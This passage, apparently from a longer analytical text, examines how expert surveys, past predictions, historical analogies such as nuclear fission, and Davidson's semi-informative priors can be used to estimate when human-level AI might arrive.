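This matters more for FAOL than for HLMI, which respondents on average expect fairly soon. The fixed-years group usually gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. If AI Impacts used those years for FAOL in 2023, the last one was 2073, 43 years before the headline date of 2116. For that half of the respondents, the curve around 2116 would then come from extending a gamma distribution fitted to their answers for earlier years.

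### Naming a year or naming a probability

In 2023, AI researchers who were asked how likely HLMI was by certain fixed years typically gave answers that implied a 50% chance by 2057. Those asked instead when HLMI would reach certain fixed probabilities typically gave answers that implied a 50% chance by 2040. The published figure of 2047 combines the two groups. Grace and colleagues found that asking about fixed years gave later dates in all three of the rounds they report, and not only for HLMI.

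Baobao Zhang and colleagues found much the same in their 2019 survey, in which 524 of the 2,652 invited machine learning researchers took part. Waits were 57% shorter with fixed probabilities than with fixed years, so someone whose answers implied a 40-year wait with fixed years would typically have said about 17 years with fixed probabilities. They also used regressions to estimate how strongly each of several factors was associated with the dates people gave, holding the others constant. In the regression with the most factors, only the framing predicted the dates.

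The dates also depend partly on who answers. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those whose first degree was from North America. But remarkably, the format of the question, which carries no information about AI, matters as much as anything researchers know or have experienced.

Neither team has established why asking about fixed years produces later dates. One possible reason is that people hesitate to give extreme probabilities. Someone asked how likely HLMI is within fifty years might cautiously answer 60%. Asked instead for the year by which HLMI is 90% likely, she may choose one that simply sounds far off, such as fifty years from now. She would then have given HLMI both a 60% and a 90% chance of arriving by the same year.

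In 2019, Zhang and colleagues also got new dates from 49 people who had answered the 2016 survey. The year at which their average probability of HLMI reached 50% had moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift was not statistically significant, so it may have been chance. They may also have changed their minds, although it isn't obvious what in the AI research of 2016 to 2019 would have made them more pessimistic. Asking the same people twice in one month would be a cleaner test, because they would learn very little in between.

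### How much of the way is behind us?

Instead of asking for a date, a survey can ask how far the field has come and calculate the date from that. If a research area has covered a fraction f of the distance to human level in a certain number of years, and carries on at the same speed, then

years still to go = years so far × (1 − f) ÷ f

The economist Robin Hanson informally asked researchers he met how far their own areas had come toward human level in the past twenty years. Their answers implied that human level was some 300 to 400 years away. For example, if a researcher said 5% of the way, the remaining 95% would take 20 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 380 years at the same pace.

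When AI Impacts asked a similar question in an earlier round of its survey, the answers implied about 36 years. In 2023 they implied 19. The 2023 result is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI directly, but Grace and colleagues note that it is much shorter than the 93 years for FAOL.

The two versions of this method may differ tenfold because Hanson, whose sample was small and who chose it himself, happened to ask pessimists. They also asked about different periods. AI Impacts asked about progress since each respondent had started working in the area, which for many was probably much less than Hanson's twenty years. A researcher who says 12% after five years implies about 37 years to go, while one who says 12% after twenty years implies 147. If people tend to pick some modest percentage whatever the period, newer researchers will appear to expect human-level AI sooner.

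The formula is also very sensitive to small differences between low percentages. After twenty years, an answer of 5% implies 380 years to go, and 10% implies 180. Few people could say with confidence which is right, so the estimate can change by 200 years because of a difference the respondent can hardly perceive.

The calculation also assumes that progress moves at a constant speed, which most respondents don't believe. In 2023, 60% said that their area had moved faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17% said the first half. Accounting for acceleration would shorten the waits. But the question covers one research area at a time, and a machine can't match people at everything until the slowest area reaches human level.

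Asking researchers what fraction of the way to human-level AI they have come is close to asking them for a route. They may know how much progress they have made, but to express it as a fraction they must also know how much remains. Researchers who don't know the remaining steps can only guess the fraction, just as they would have guessed the date, and calculating a date from that fraction makes the guess look like a measurement.

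### Asking whether before asking when

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) separately about whether AGI will come at all, which handles that doubt better than the gamma curves do. The median answers, mentioned earlier, were an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the year if that happens.

To find the year of even odds overall, suppose that one person holds both median views. She needs the year T for which

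0.8 × P(by T, given AGI before 2100) = 0.5

so the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%. It reaches 50% in 2050, by definition, and 100% by 2100. If it rises steadily in between, it passes 62.5% in about 2062 or 2063. If the years soon after 2050 are likelier than those near the end of the century, which seems reasonable, it passes that level somewhat sooner. In either case the unconditional median is later than 2050.

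The size of the correction depends on the answer to the first question. If that answer is 90% instead of 80%, with the same steady rise, the year of even odds would be about 2056. At 60% it would be 2083, and below 50% there would be no such year before 2100. Two experts could therefore agree about the timing and still give dates decades apart, and a survey that asked each for a single year would not show why.

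The Institute has not shown that the answers to its two questions are unaffected by wording. But the two questions let a reader see how much of the doubt is about the date and how much is about everything else, such as whether governments will ban AGI.

### Who answers, and how much thought they have given it

Critics have also questioned whether the AI Impacts respondents are the right people to ask. One reader commented under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) that only 15% had replied, and that researchers who do not worry about AI's risks may not have opened the survey. Such participation bias could be serious when so few people reply. If half of the respondents hold some opinion, they make up only 7.5% of everyone invited, and the share of all invited researchers who hold it could in principle be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%.

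Grace and colleagues give several replies:

- A rate of 15% is typical for such a large survey. Across 199 surveys that another researcher had analysed, the median was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%.
- They paid people to take part and kept hints about the subject out of the invitation, so that people with strong views would not be especially drawn to it.
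- In 2023, 95% of those who began the survey finished it, and more than 90% of the people who saw any given question answered it.
- Most groups whose response rates they could compare had replied at similar rates.
- Only 7.6% of respondents said that they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject had not taken over the sample.

These replies make a large bias less likely without ruling it out. Surveyors can compare response rates for identifiable groups, such as senior and junior researchers, but they don't know the opinions of people who never replied. The commenter's worry also applies more directly to the survey's questions about risk than to those about dates, since a researcher can be relaxed about AI and still expect it to reach human level next year. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading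 AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

Others might suspect that the dates reflect the interests of the researchers surveyed or of the surveys' funders. AI researchers benefit when people think their field is about to transform the world, and part of AI Impacts' funding for these surveys came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which also pays for work on the dangers of AI. Grace and colleagues name their funders and have published the questions and the anonymised data so that anyone can redo the calculations. Such interests could well shift all the dates in one direction, but they could not explain why one randomly chosen half of the sample expected HLMI seventeen years sooner than the other half.

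The reply about the 7.6% is a good answer to the charge that the respondents are zealots, but it is also the most awkward of the replies, because it means that more than nine in ten had not thought extensively about the question they were answering. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI research and not in forecasting, but add that an average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate. That is true when the errors point in different directions and cancel out, as they may when a crowd guesses the weight of an ox. Averaging cannot remove the error when a question's framing pushes nearly everybody the same way.

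### Are the answers made up on the spot?

The simplest explanation is that most respondents had no date in mind before the survey asked for one, so they used whatever the question suggested to produce a number that seemed sensible. This fits both the small share who had thought hard about timing and the size of the framing effects.

People whose answers change with the wording may still have had a belief beforehand. A woman who sees a stranger across the street may guess "about forty" if asked his age and "probably under fifty-five" if asked for an upper limit. She has some information about his age, because no wording would get her to say he was nine. Similarly, AI researchers in 2023 gave dates from 2040 to 2116 depending on the question, but on average they didn't expect HLMI within a year or two, or put it five hundred years away. Their belief may be real but very vague, in which case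 the wording determines which part of a wide range they report.

Some of their answers hardly changed with the wording. AI Impacts asked about human extinction, or something comparably bad, in four different ways, and in 2023 the median was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other, according to its *FAQ* about the survey's methods. Researchers may have a more settled opinion about extinction than about dates, but 5% may equally be what people say when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't dismiss it". In a study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of AI's risk to humanity were nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of very improbable events. So even when people answer similar questions consistently, their estimates might change if the question were put differently.

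Experts' dates probably change with the wording of the question partly because no route to human-level AI is known. A researcher who can't list the remaining steps can't use them to calculate a date, as a driver on her way to Leeds can calculate her arrival time from the miles left and the traffic. The driver would do the same calculation however her friend phrased the question.

The lack of a known route can't be the whole explanation, because asking about fixed years produced later dates for individual tasks as well as for HLMI. Some of these tasks, such as fine-tuning a language model without human help, were close to what existing systems could do. People who know how something will be done can still be bad at expressing their uncertainty about when. If lacking a route adds to this difficulty, framing should have a larger effect for milestones that need an undiscovered method than for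 those that need only more work.

The most direct test would be to ask researchers whether they know of a route, ask them for dates under randomly chosen framings, and compare how much the framing shifts the dates in each group. Müller and Bostrom asked about methods, but they worded the question about dates the same way for everyone. If the framing shifted the dates only among people who didn't claim to know a route, the lack of a route would be the likely cause. If it shifted both groups' dates by the same amount, that would count against the claim that knowing the method makes a forecast firm, and it would also cast doubt on the dates given by people who claimed to know a route.

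## Can anyone predict when an undiscovered method will be found?

The dates experts give for human-level AI shift with the wording of the question, and an old philosophical argument suggests that nobody could do much better. The philosopher Karl Popper was attacking historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out its future. He gave the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), and Mises Wire, an online magazine, reduces it to three steps:

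1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The argument depends almost entirely on its second step. Popper thought this step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", as the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him. If someone could already state a future discovery, they would have made it.

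Alasdair MacIntyre repeats the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age example. A man predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is, so he describes the rim, the hub and the axle. By describing the wheel he has invented it, so nobody else can invent it later.

He gets into this difficulty only because he has to say what a wheel is. He could have predicted, without any notion of a wheel, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones within ten years, and he would also have been right if they had found rollers. The argument rules out predicting the discovery of a particular method that nobody has yet thought of. A date for human-level AI requires predicting only that somebody will discover some method by a given year, which the argument allows.

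The journalist Samuel Brittan therefore went too far when he wrote that Popper's book "puts paid to all attempts at futurology", in a review quoted by its publisher, Routledge. But Popper's point still matters in practice, because a list of remaining steps cannot include an idea that nobody has had. People can forecast when an undiscovered method will be found without contradicting themselves, but to do it well they need evidence other than such a list.

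### Ninety-five dates

One way to find out whether experts have such evidence is to look at their past predictions. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) does this. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

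The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year given for a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. When people predicted something slightly above or below human level, he used their date unchanged.

These rules can mislead. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that they could assign a person who expects AI "within about 100 years" a date fifty years earlier than a person who expects it "in about 100 years", though the two probably mean much the same.

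The predicted dates varied widely. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, give a standard deviation of 26 years, even after excluding dates beyond 2100. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to make the work seem important but too far off for the predictor to be proved wrong soon.

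Armstrong and Sotala tested a rival suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and in only 12 was the predicted date within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Research on expertise gives reason to expect that predictions of human-level AI will be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they do the same task repeatedly, learn quickly whether they were right, and can break the problem into parts. Someone who predicts human-level AI usually does it once or twice and may wait decades to learn the result.

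Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging findings were two comparisons that have not held up well. They reported that experts' predicted dates looked just like those of non-experts, and just like those of 15 predictions that had already failed.

### A misread column

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the first comparison came from a mistake with a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. Eight columns recorded how people had reached their predictions, and one of these, "expert authority", apparently marked predictions that rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have read that column as a list of experts.

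As a result, several people were counted as both experts and non-experts. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were classed as experts when they gave no reasons for their predictions and as non-experts when they did. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made the error, but the 2014 paper was published before anyone had noticed it and repeats the finding.

Armstrong then compared the predictions again, this time by the predictor's field.

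| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, but they are tiny. The percentages fit groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so the 50% among "others" probably represents four people. The table also can't show who was right. AI researchers might differ from outsiders because they know more, or because people who expect AI soon are more likely to go into the field.

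AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a subtler flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Longer-range predictions take longer to fail, so the failed predictions should be shorter-range on average than the whole collection. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2005, the 10-year predictions from 1980 and 1990 and the 20-year predictions from 1980 would have failed. Two-thirds of the failures would be 10-year predictions, and none would be 30-year predictions. If the failed predictions instead look the same as the whole collection, recent predictors must have chosen distant dates less often than earlier ones did, so the resemblance is not evidence that recent predictions are like the failures.

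AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000, using a cleaned version of the data with 65 predictions. The predicted wait for AI was about the same in both periods. The exceptions were six predictions from before 1980, which all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The chance of that happening by luck is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

All these people also chose to publish their predictions, and people who expect AI soon have more reason to publish. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that this bias shifts the median predicted date earlier by less than ten years. The collection was also far from complete, since *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018.

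People's predicted dates for human-level AI are scattered, and the typical wait they predict has hardly changed in decades. A sensible forecaster might also keep giving the same wait, so this doesn't prove that they are guessing. One reader of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) compared the situation to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty after fifty failures, so someone who says "twenty more rolls" every time is making no mistake. However, this person knows that the die has twenty sides. Someone who didn't know would have to suspect, as the failures mounted, that it had more.

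### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala expect predictions to be much better for goals that need "grind", meaning hard work and money applied to a problem, than for goals that need "insight", meaning new, unexpected ideas. People can predict grind fairly well. Managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take, provided they aren't working on it themselves, and even video game studios, whose work is partly creative, rarely miss their release dates by a huge margin. By contrast, mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove a famous conjecture.

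The difference is one of degree, and arithmetic shows where it comes from. Suppose a goal requires some number of discoveries, one after another, that each arrives at random as in the die example, and that the total wait averages 40 years however many discoveries are needed.

| Discoveries needed in turn | Average wait for each | 10% chance of finishing within | 90% chance of finishing within |
|---|---|---|---|
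| 1 | 40 years | 4 years | 92 years |
| 2 | 20 years | 11 years | 78 years |
| 4 | 10 years | 17 years | 67 years |
| 25 | 1.6 years | 30 years | 51 years |

When a goal depends on a single discovery, the late date is more than twenty times as far off as the early one. With twenty-five small discoveries, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and the goal becomes nearly as predictable as ordinary work. This is probably why Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, held for so long. Engineers kept needing new ideas to sustain it, but no single idea mattered much.

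The table also helps interpret the surveys. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance within about 10 years and a 90% chance within about 63. The second wait is between six and seven times the first, which is closest to the row for two discoveries. The gamma curve that fitted the median 2016 answers about full automation, with k = 4 and θ = 28, describes the total wait for four successive discoveries that take an average of 28 years each. Few respondents can have been thinking of anything so definite, but their ranges would be reasonable for people who knew how many discoveries were missing and how fast such discoveries usually come. People who know neither should give wider ranges.

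Armstrong and Sotala add that AI is harder to predict than a mathematical proof in one respect. Mathematicians know exactly what a proof of their conjecture has to show, whereas AI researchers may not know what the missing insights are about. This would matter less if any one of several insights would be enough, but Armstrong and Sotala think we would need good grounds to assume that.

Armstrong and Sotala do not conclude that people should trust every forecast based on grind. Many predictors say that AI will arrive when computers become as powerful as brains, and use Moore's law to work out the year. This is a forecast based on grind, but it is only as good as its assumption that no new idea will be needed, which these predictors do not argue for. Armstrong and Sotala name brain emulation as one of the few cases in which somebody has argued for that assumption convincingly.

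### From "moonshine" to a squash court

Nuclear energy is the standard example of a discovery that experts failed to foresee. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Contemporary reports of the speech differ in wording, but all include that word. He reasoned that firing particles at atoms, the only method he knew, used more energy on average than it released. Nobody discovered fission until five years later, although Yudkowsky writes that Rutherford was dismissing energy from it.

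The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction within about a day, while crossing a street in London. If a neutron could make an atom release more than one further neutron, the reaction would spread by itself. Stuart Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, says that the official position went "from never to sixteen hours". But after sixteen hours Szilard had only an idea, and he knew of no element in which it would work.

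The table shows how the route developed. Most of it comes from Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

| Date | What physicists had | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, which he kept secret | An element in which it would work |
| 1934 | Experiments in which Enrico Fermi's team split uranium atoms and thought they had made heavier ones | The right explanation, which Ida Noddack suggested that year without proof and with little effect |
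| January 1939 | Fission, which Otto Hahn had discovered the month before | Evidence that fission releases enough neutrons |
| April 1939 | Measurements by Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team showing that it does | A working design, pure enough materials and government money |
| December 1942 | The first reactor, which Fermi's team built in a squash court in Chicago | |

Fermi gave his famous 10 percent estimate in early 1939, when he already knew about fission but doubted whether it would release the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes how Fermi heard about the idea of a chain reaction and answered "Nuts!" When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what that meant, he said "10 percent". The story comes from recollections that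 Szilard recorded many years later. The website places it right after the events of 1933, so readers could easily think Fermi was rejecting the idea when it was new.

This makes the estimate less foolish than it looks. Fermi was guessing the result of a measurement that Joliot-Curie's team would publish within months, not predicting a date. Events that a good forecaster calls 10% likely should happen one time in ten, so we would need to see many of Fermi's 10% estimates before calling him a bad judge. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years away if it was possible at all, but he says he did not keep the citation, so it is best not to rely on that remark.

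Better evidence comes from how physicists arrived at the idea of a neutron chain reaction. Between 1933 and 1938, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of it. When news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of it independently within about a week. Once physicists knew about fission, the idea was almost obvious. A physicist in 1938 who judged how far off nuclear energy was by how hard the problem seemed would have been badly wrong, and working harder on the estimate would not have corrected it.

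From April 1939 physicists could name most of the remaining steps towards a reactor, and the first reactor ran less than four years later. Even then, knowing the route was not enough to predict the date. The head of the American programme filed away a crucial British report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the last three years of the programme as in the first three, and nobody could have predicted that increase from the physics.

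Russell doubts that AI could surprise us in the same way, because it needs more than one breakthrough. But nuclear energy needed at least two, the chain reaction and fission, and it still came as a surprise. Needing a second breakthrough did give people more time. Russell says it took five or six years to demonstrate a chain reaction, but that period ends with the measurements of 1939, and Szilard waited nine years to see a reactor.

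### The same feeling at fifty years and at two

Yudkowsky uses these stories, and Wilbur Wright's, to argue that experts' sense of distance tells us very little. In 1901 Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. According to Yudkowsky, when experts say that something is decades away, they are usually reporting that they don't see how to do it. But they don't see how to do it when it is fifty years away, and they often still don't see it when it is two years away. In terms of probability, he is claiming that

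P(experts see no way | 2 years away) ≈ P(experts see no way | 50 years away)

If the two sides are equal, learning that experts see no way should not change anyone's opinion about which is true.

He gives further reasons to distrust the feeling:

- The people who know most make the discovery, so what an average researcher knows is weak evidence about when it will come.
- Researchers judge difficulty by today's tools. Yudkowsky asked around and concluded that one graduate student can do in a week roughly what the whole field of neural networks could barely do five years earlier.
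- Work at the frontier always feels hard, because nobody pays experts to do what has become easy.

None of this implies that AGI is near. Yudkowsky acknowledges that when flight really was decades away, people correctly said so. His argument supports wide uncertainty in both directions.

Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named emptying a dishwasher without breaking the dishes and scoring 80 or 90% on a test of common sense in language. He concludes that people who confidently say AGI is decades away have no real model of progress.

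The silence proves less than he thinks, because his question was much harder than the panel's. An athletics fan may be certain that nobody will run a three-minute mile in the next ten years, yet hesitate when asked for the smallest improvement on the record that nobody will manage in the next two. She is unsure exactly where the limit is, but she knows that three minutes is well beyond it. The panel may have been in the same position about AGI, or they may have been bluffing, and we can't tell which from the anecdote.

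### The goals that stayed far away

A larger problem is selection bias in Yudkowsky's examples. People remember Wright's remark because he flew two years later. If he had failed, hardly anyone would know about it. To measure how well experts judge how far off a discovery is, we would also have to count the cases in which they were right.

| | Experts think it far off | Experts think it close | Total |
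|---|---|---|---|
| Reached within five years | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Not reached within five years | 81 | 9 | 90 |

The experts' opinion is quite informative here. Of the 14 goals they think close, 5 are reached in time (36%), compared with only 5 of the 86 they think far off (about 6%). Half of the ten successes therefore surprise the experts. Those five surprises would make a striking list of anecdotes, but anyone who collected only them would miss the 81 goals that the experts correctly judged to be far off.

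Fusion power is one of the nine goals in the table that experts wrongly thought were close. Fusion joins light atoms together, as the sun does, and by the early 1950s physicists had released its energy in hydrogen bombs. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a method for controlling it within two decades. Popper's argument does not rule out such a forecast, since Bhabha did not claim to know the method. More than seventy years later, no fusion power station supplies electricity to the public. A physicist who told Bhabha that fusion power was at least fifty years away would have been right, but that forecast doesn't make a good story.

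One fusion project can't cancel out one aeroplane, however. A fair test would need a sample that nobody had chosen for its outcome:

- Somebody would have to list the goals before knowing which ones people would reach. The list of 23 problems that the mathematician David Hilbert drew up in 1900 would qualify.
- The sample would have to include the goals that people have still not reached. Suppose mathematicians solved four of ten problems from 1900 after 10, 30, 60 and 90 years, and the other six are still open. The average for the solved ones is under 48 years, but most of the problems have already lasted more than 120.
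- Somebody would have to record what experts expected at the time, at regular intervals and not only when someone said something memorable.
- People would have to agree in advance on what counts as reaching each goal.

In mathematics, it is unusually clear when somebody posed a problem and when somebody solved it. AI Impacts found that the time notable conjectures stay open roughly fits an exponential curve, with a half-life of a little over a century. We would expect such a curve if a conjecture had the same chance of being settled each year, however long it had been open. With a half-life of 100 years, that chance is about 0.7% in any one year, 7% within ten years and 29% within fifty.

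These figures probably make mathematics look slower than it is. A conjecture proved within a month seldom becomes notable, and some are famous mainly because they have gone unproved for so long. The data also don't include what mathematicians expected, so they can't show whether conjectures that seemed close to being proved were more likely to be. They do show that someone with no idea how to prove a conjecture can still reasonably estimate the chance that it will be proved by a given year.

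To do the same for human-level AI, forecasters would have to decide which past goals resemble it. A conjecture may occupy a few dozen mathematicians, whereas companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. That money should speed up the search if many people can look for the missing method at once. It may help much less if the method is like fission, which went unrecognised for four years after Fermi's team produced it.

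## How can timing be given a probability when the route is unknown?

Even if no one knows how to build human-level AI, we know that researchers have been trying since 1956 without success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn a record like that into a probability. Davidson (2021) adapted his method to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

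Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Each year she hears how much effort has gone into AI research and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing about how the research is going. He asks what probability she should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

### From sunrises to failures

Laplace considered someone who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen on each of the last N days. She shouldn't be certain that it will rise tomorrow, especially if N is small. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2), which is the share of successes in her record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

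For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. Davidson keeps the one imaginary success but allows more imaginary failures, to represent how hard the problem looked at the outset. If f is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the very first year, there are 1/f − 1 imaginary failures. When f is 1/300, for example, there are 299. The forecast follows in four steps:

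1. After n real failures, the record contains one success in 1/f + n trials, so the chance of success next year is 1 ÷ (1/f + n).
2. The chance of failure next year is therefore (1/f − 1 + n) ÷ (1/f + n).
3. If next year fails, the chance that the year after fails too is (1/f + n) ÷ (1/f + n + 1). When we multiply the two chances, 1/f + n cancels, and something similar happens with each further year. The chance that all of the next m years fail is (1/f − 1 + n) ÷ (1/f − 1 + n + m).
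4. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

P(success within m years) = m ÷ (1/f − 1 + n + m)

In other words, the chance is the number of years ahead divided by the total of imaginary failures, real failures and years ahead.

Davidson counts each year without AGI as a failure, which gives 64 failures from 1956 to the end of 2020, with 16 years left until the end of 2036. If 2026 also ends without AGI, the count will be 70, with 10 years left.

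| | Laplace's rule (f = 1/2) | f = 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2036, after 64 failures | 16 ÷ (1 + 64 + 16) = 19.8% | 16 ÷ (299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2% |
| 2027–2036, after 70 failures | 10 ÷ (1 + 70 + 10) = 12.3% | 10 ÷ (299 + 70 + 10) = 2.6% |

Laplace's rule is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. Applied in 1956, it gives a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, even though most ambitious research takes much longer than a year. Davidson compares this reasoning to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month, when most buildings last much longer.

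The rule's answer also depends on how long each trial lasts. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of AGI within the first ten years rises from 91% to 99%. Choosing f to suit the length of the trial removes this problem. For example, 299 years of imaginary failures become 3,588 months, and every other number in the formula is also multiplied by twelve, so the answer stays the same.

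### How hard did it look in 1956?

Davidson found that f affects the forecast more than anything else. To choose a value for f, he looked at four reference classes, or groups of cases that resemble AGI in some way.

| Reference class | Davidson's evidence or assumption | What it suggests for f |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 |
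| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, with less than half a success expected in ten years | Below 1/100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two in all of history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About one in 170 of the open ones solved each year | About 1/170 |

He considers the first class the most relevant, but it is a list of successes, so it has the same selection bias as the story of Wilbur Wright. He tries to correct for this with the cautious figure of 1/300, which corresponds to a 25% chance of AGI within a century of starting. The conjectures have the best data, but he thinks they resemble AGI least.

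One can check the method by applying it to the technologies of 2020. If it gave each of ten proposed technologies a good chance of arriving within a decade, it would predict far more upheaval than anyone should expect.

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. He described all of these arguments as fairly weak. The range gives probabilities of 1.5% to 8.9% for AGI by 2036. He also tried half an imaginary success instead of one, which makes the forecaster learn faster from failure, but this lowered the central probability of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

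Researchers' long failure to build AGI is weaker evidence that it must be far off than people sometimes suggest. How much the failures should lower someone's estimate depends on how likely she thought success was at the start. Someone who started with f at 1/300 would, after seventy failures, have lowered her estimate for the next year only to 1/370, while someone who expected quick success would have to lower hers much more. According to Davidson, anyone who gives AGI by 2036 a probability well below 5% must do so mainly because she thought it extremely hard before anyone had tried.

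### Busy years

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore repeated the calculation, counting as a trial either a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have put into AI or a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run so far. He used percentages because he didn't know how much research or computing power AGI would need, even to within a factor of a thousand.

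He set the chance per trial by asking how fast an ordinary field grows. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and a field growing at that rate should get the same forecast as before. AI was growing by about 11% a year, judging by its published papers. At that rate, one year of AI research contains as many 1% steps as about two and a half years in an ordinary field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 and the next 16 as 40, so with f at 1/300 the forecast nearly doubles:

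40 ÷ (299 + 159 + 40) = 8%

He needed to know how many doublings of computing power count as much as one doubling of research. His main evidence was that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a standard image-recognition task 44-fold in seven years. If research roughly doubled in that time, one doubling of research was equivalent to about five and a half doublings of computing power, and he used five. An ordinary field takes about 16.5 years to double its total research, so each doubling of computing power counts as about 3.3 ordinary years.

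This method put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 7% if the largest training run by then cost $100 million, and at 13% if it cost $100 billion. Davidson's central estimate based on computing power was higher, at 15%, because he also gave weight to estimates based on the brain and to a later starting date.

For his final estimate, he gave 30% of the initial weight to each of the three kinds of trial and the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then moved some weight away from the versions that had given AGI the highest probability of arriving by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. His low estimate of 1% combined an f of 1/1000 with no weight on computing power, and his high estimate of 18% combined an f of 1/100 with a starting date that was probably 2000.

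The central estimate was only a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the method by Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gives about 2044 as the year the chance reaches 10%. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the chance reached 50% close to that year.

### What seventy failures say about impossibility

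The formula by itself assumes that AGI is possible, because the chance of success approaches 100% as the years go on. Suppose the woman in isolation starts out 20% confident that AGI is impossible. Each failure should then raise that figure a little, because failure is certain if AGI is impossible and only likely if it isn't.

With f at 1/300, the chance of 70 failures in a row if AGI is possible is 299 ÷ 369, or 81%. Her new probability that it is impossible is therefore

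0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.81) ≈ 24%

Seventy years of failure have raised her probability that AGI is impossible from 20% to 24%. Multiplying by the remaining 76% chance that it is possible lowers her forecast for AGI arriving in 2027–2036 from 2.6% to 2.0%.

The table shows the same calculation for other values of f.

| f | Belief that AGI is impossible after 70 failures | Chance by 2036 if it is possible | Overall chance by 2036 |
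|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 95% | 12.3% | 0.7% |
| 1/100 | 30% | 5.6% | 3.9% |
| 1/300 | 24% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
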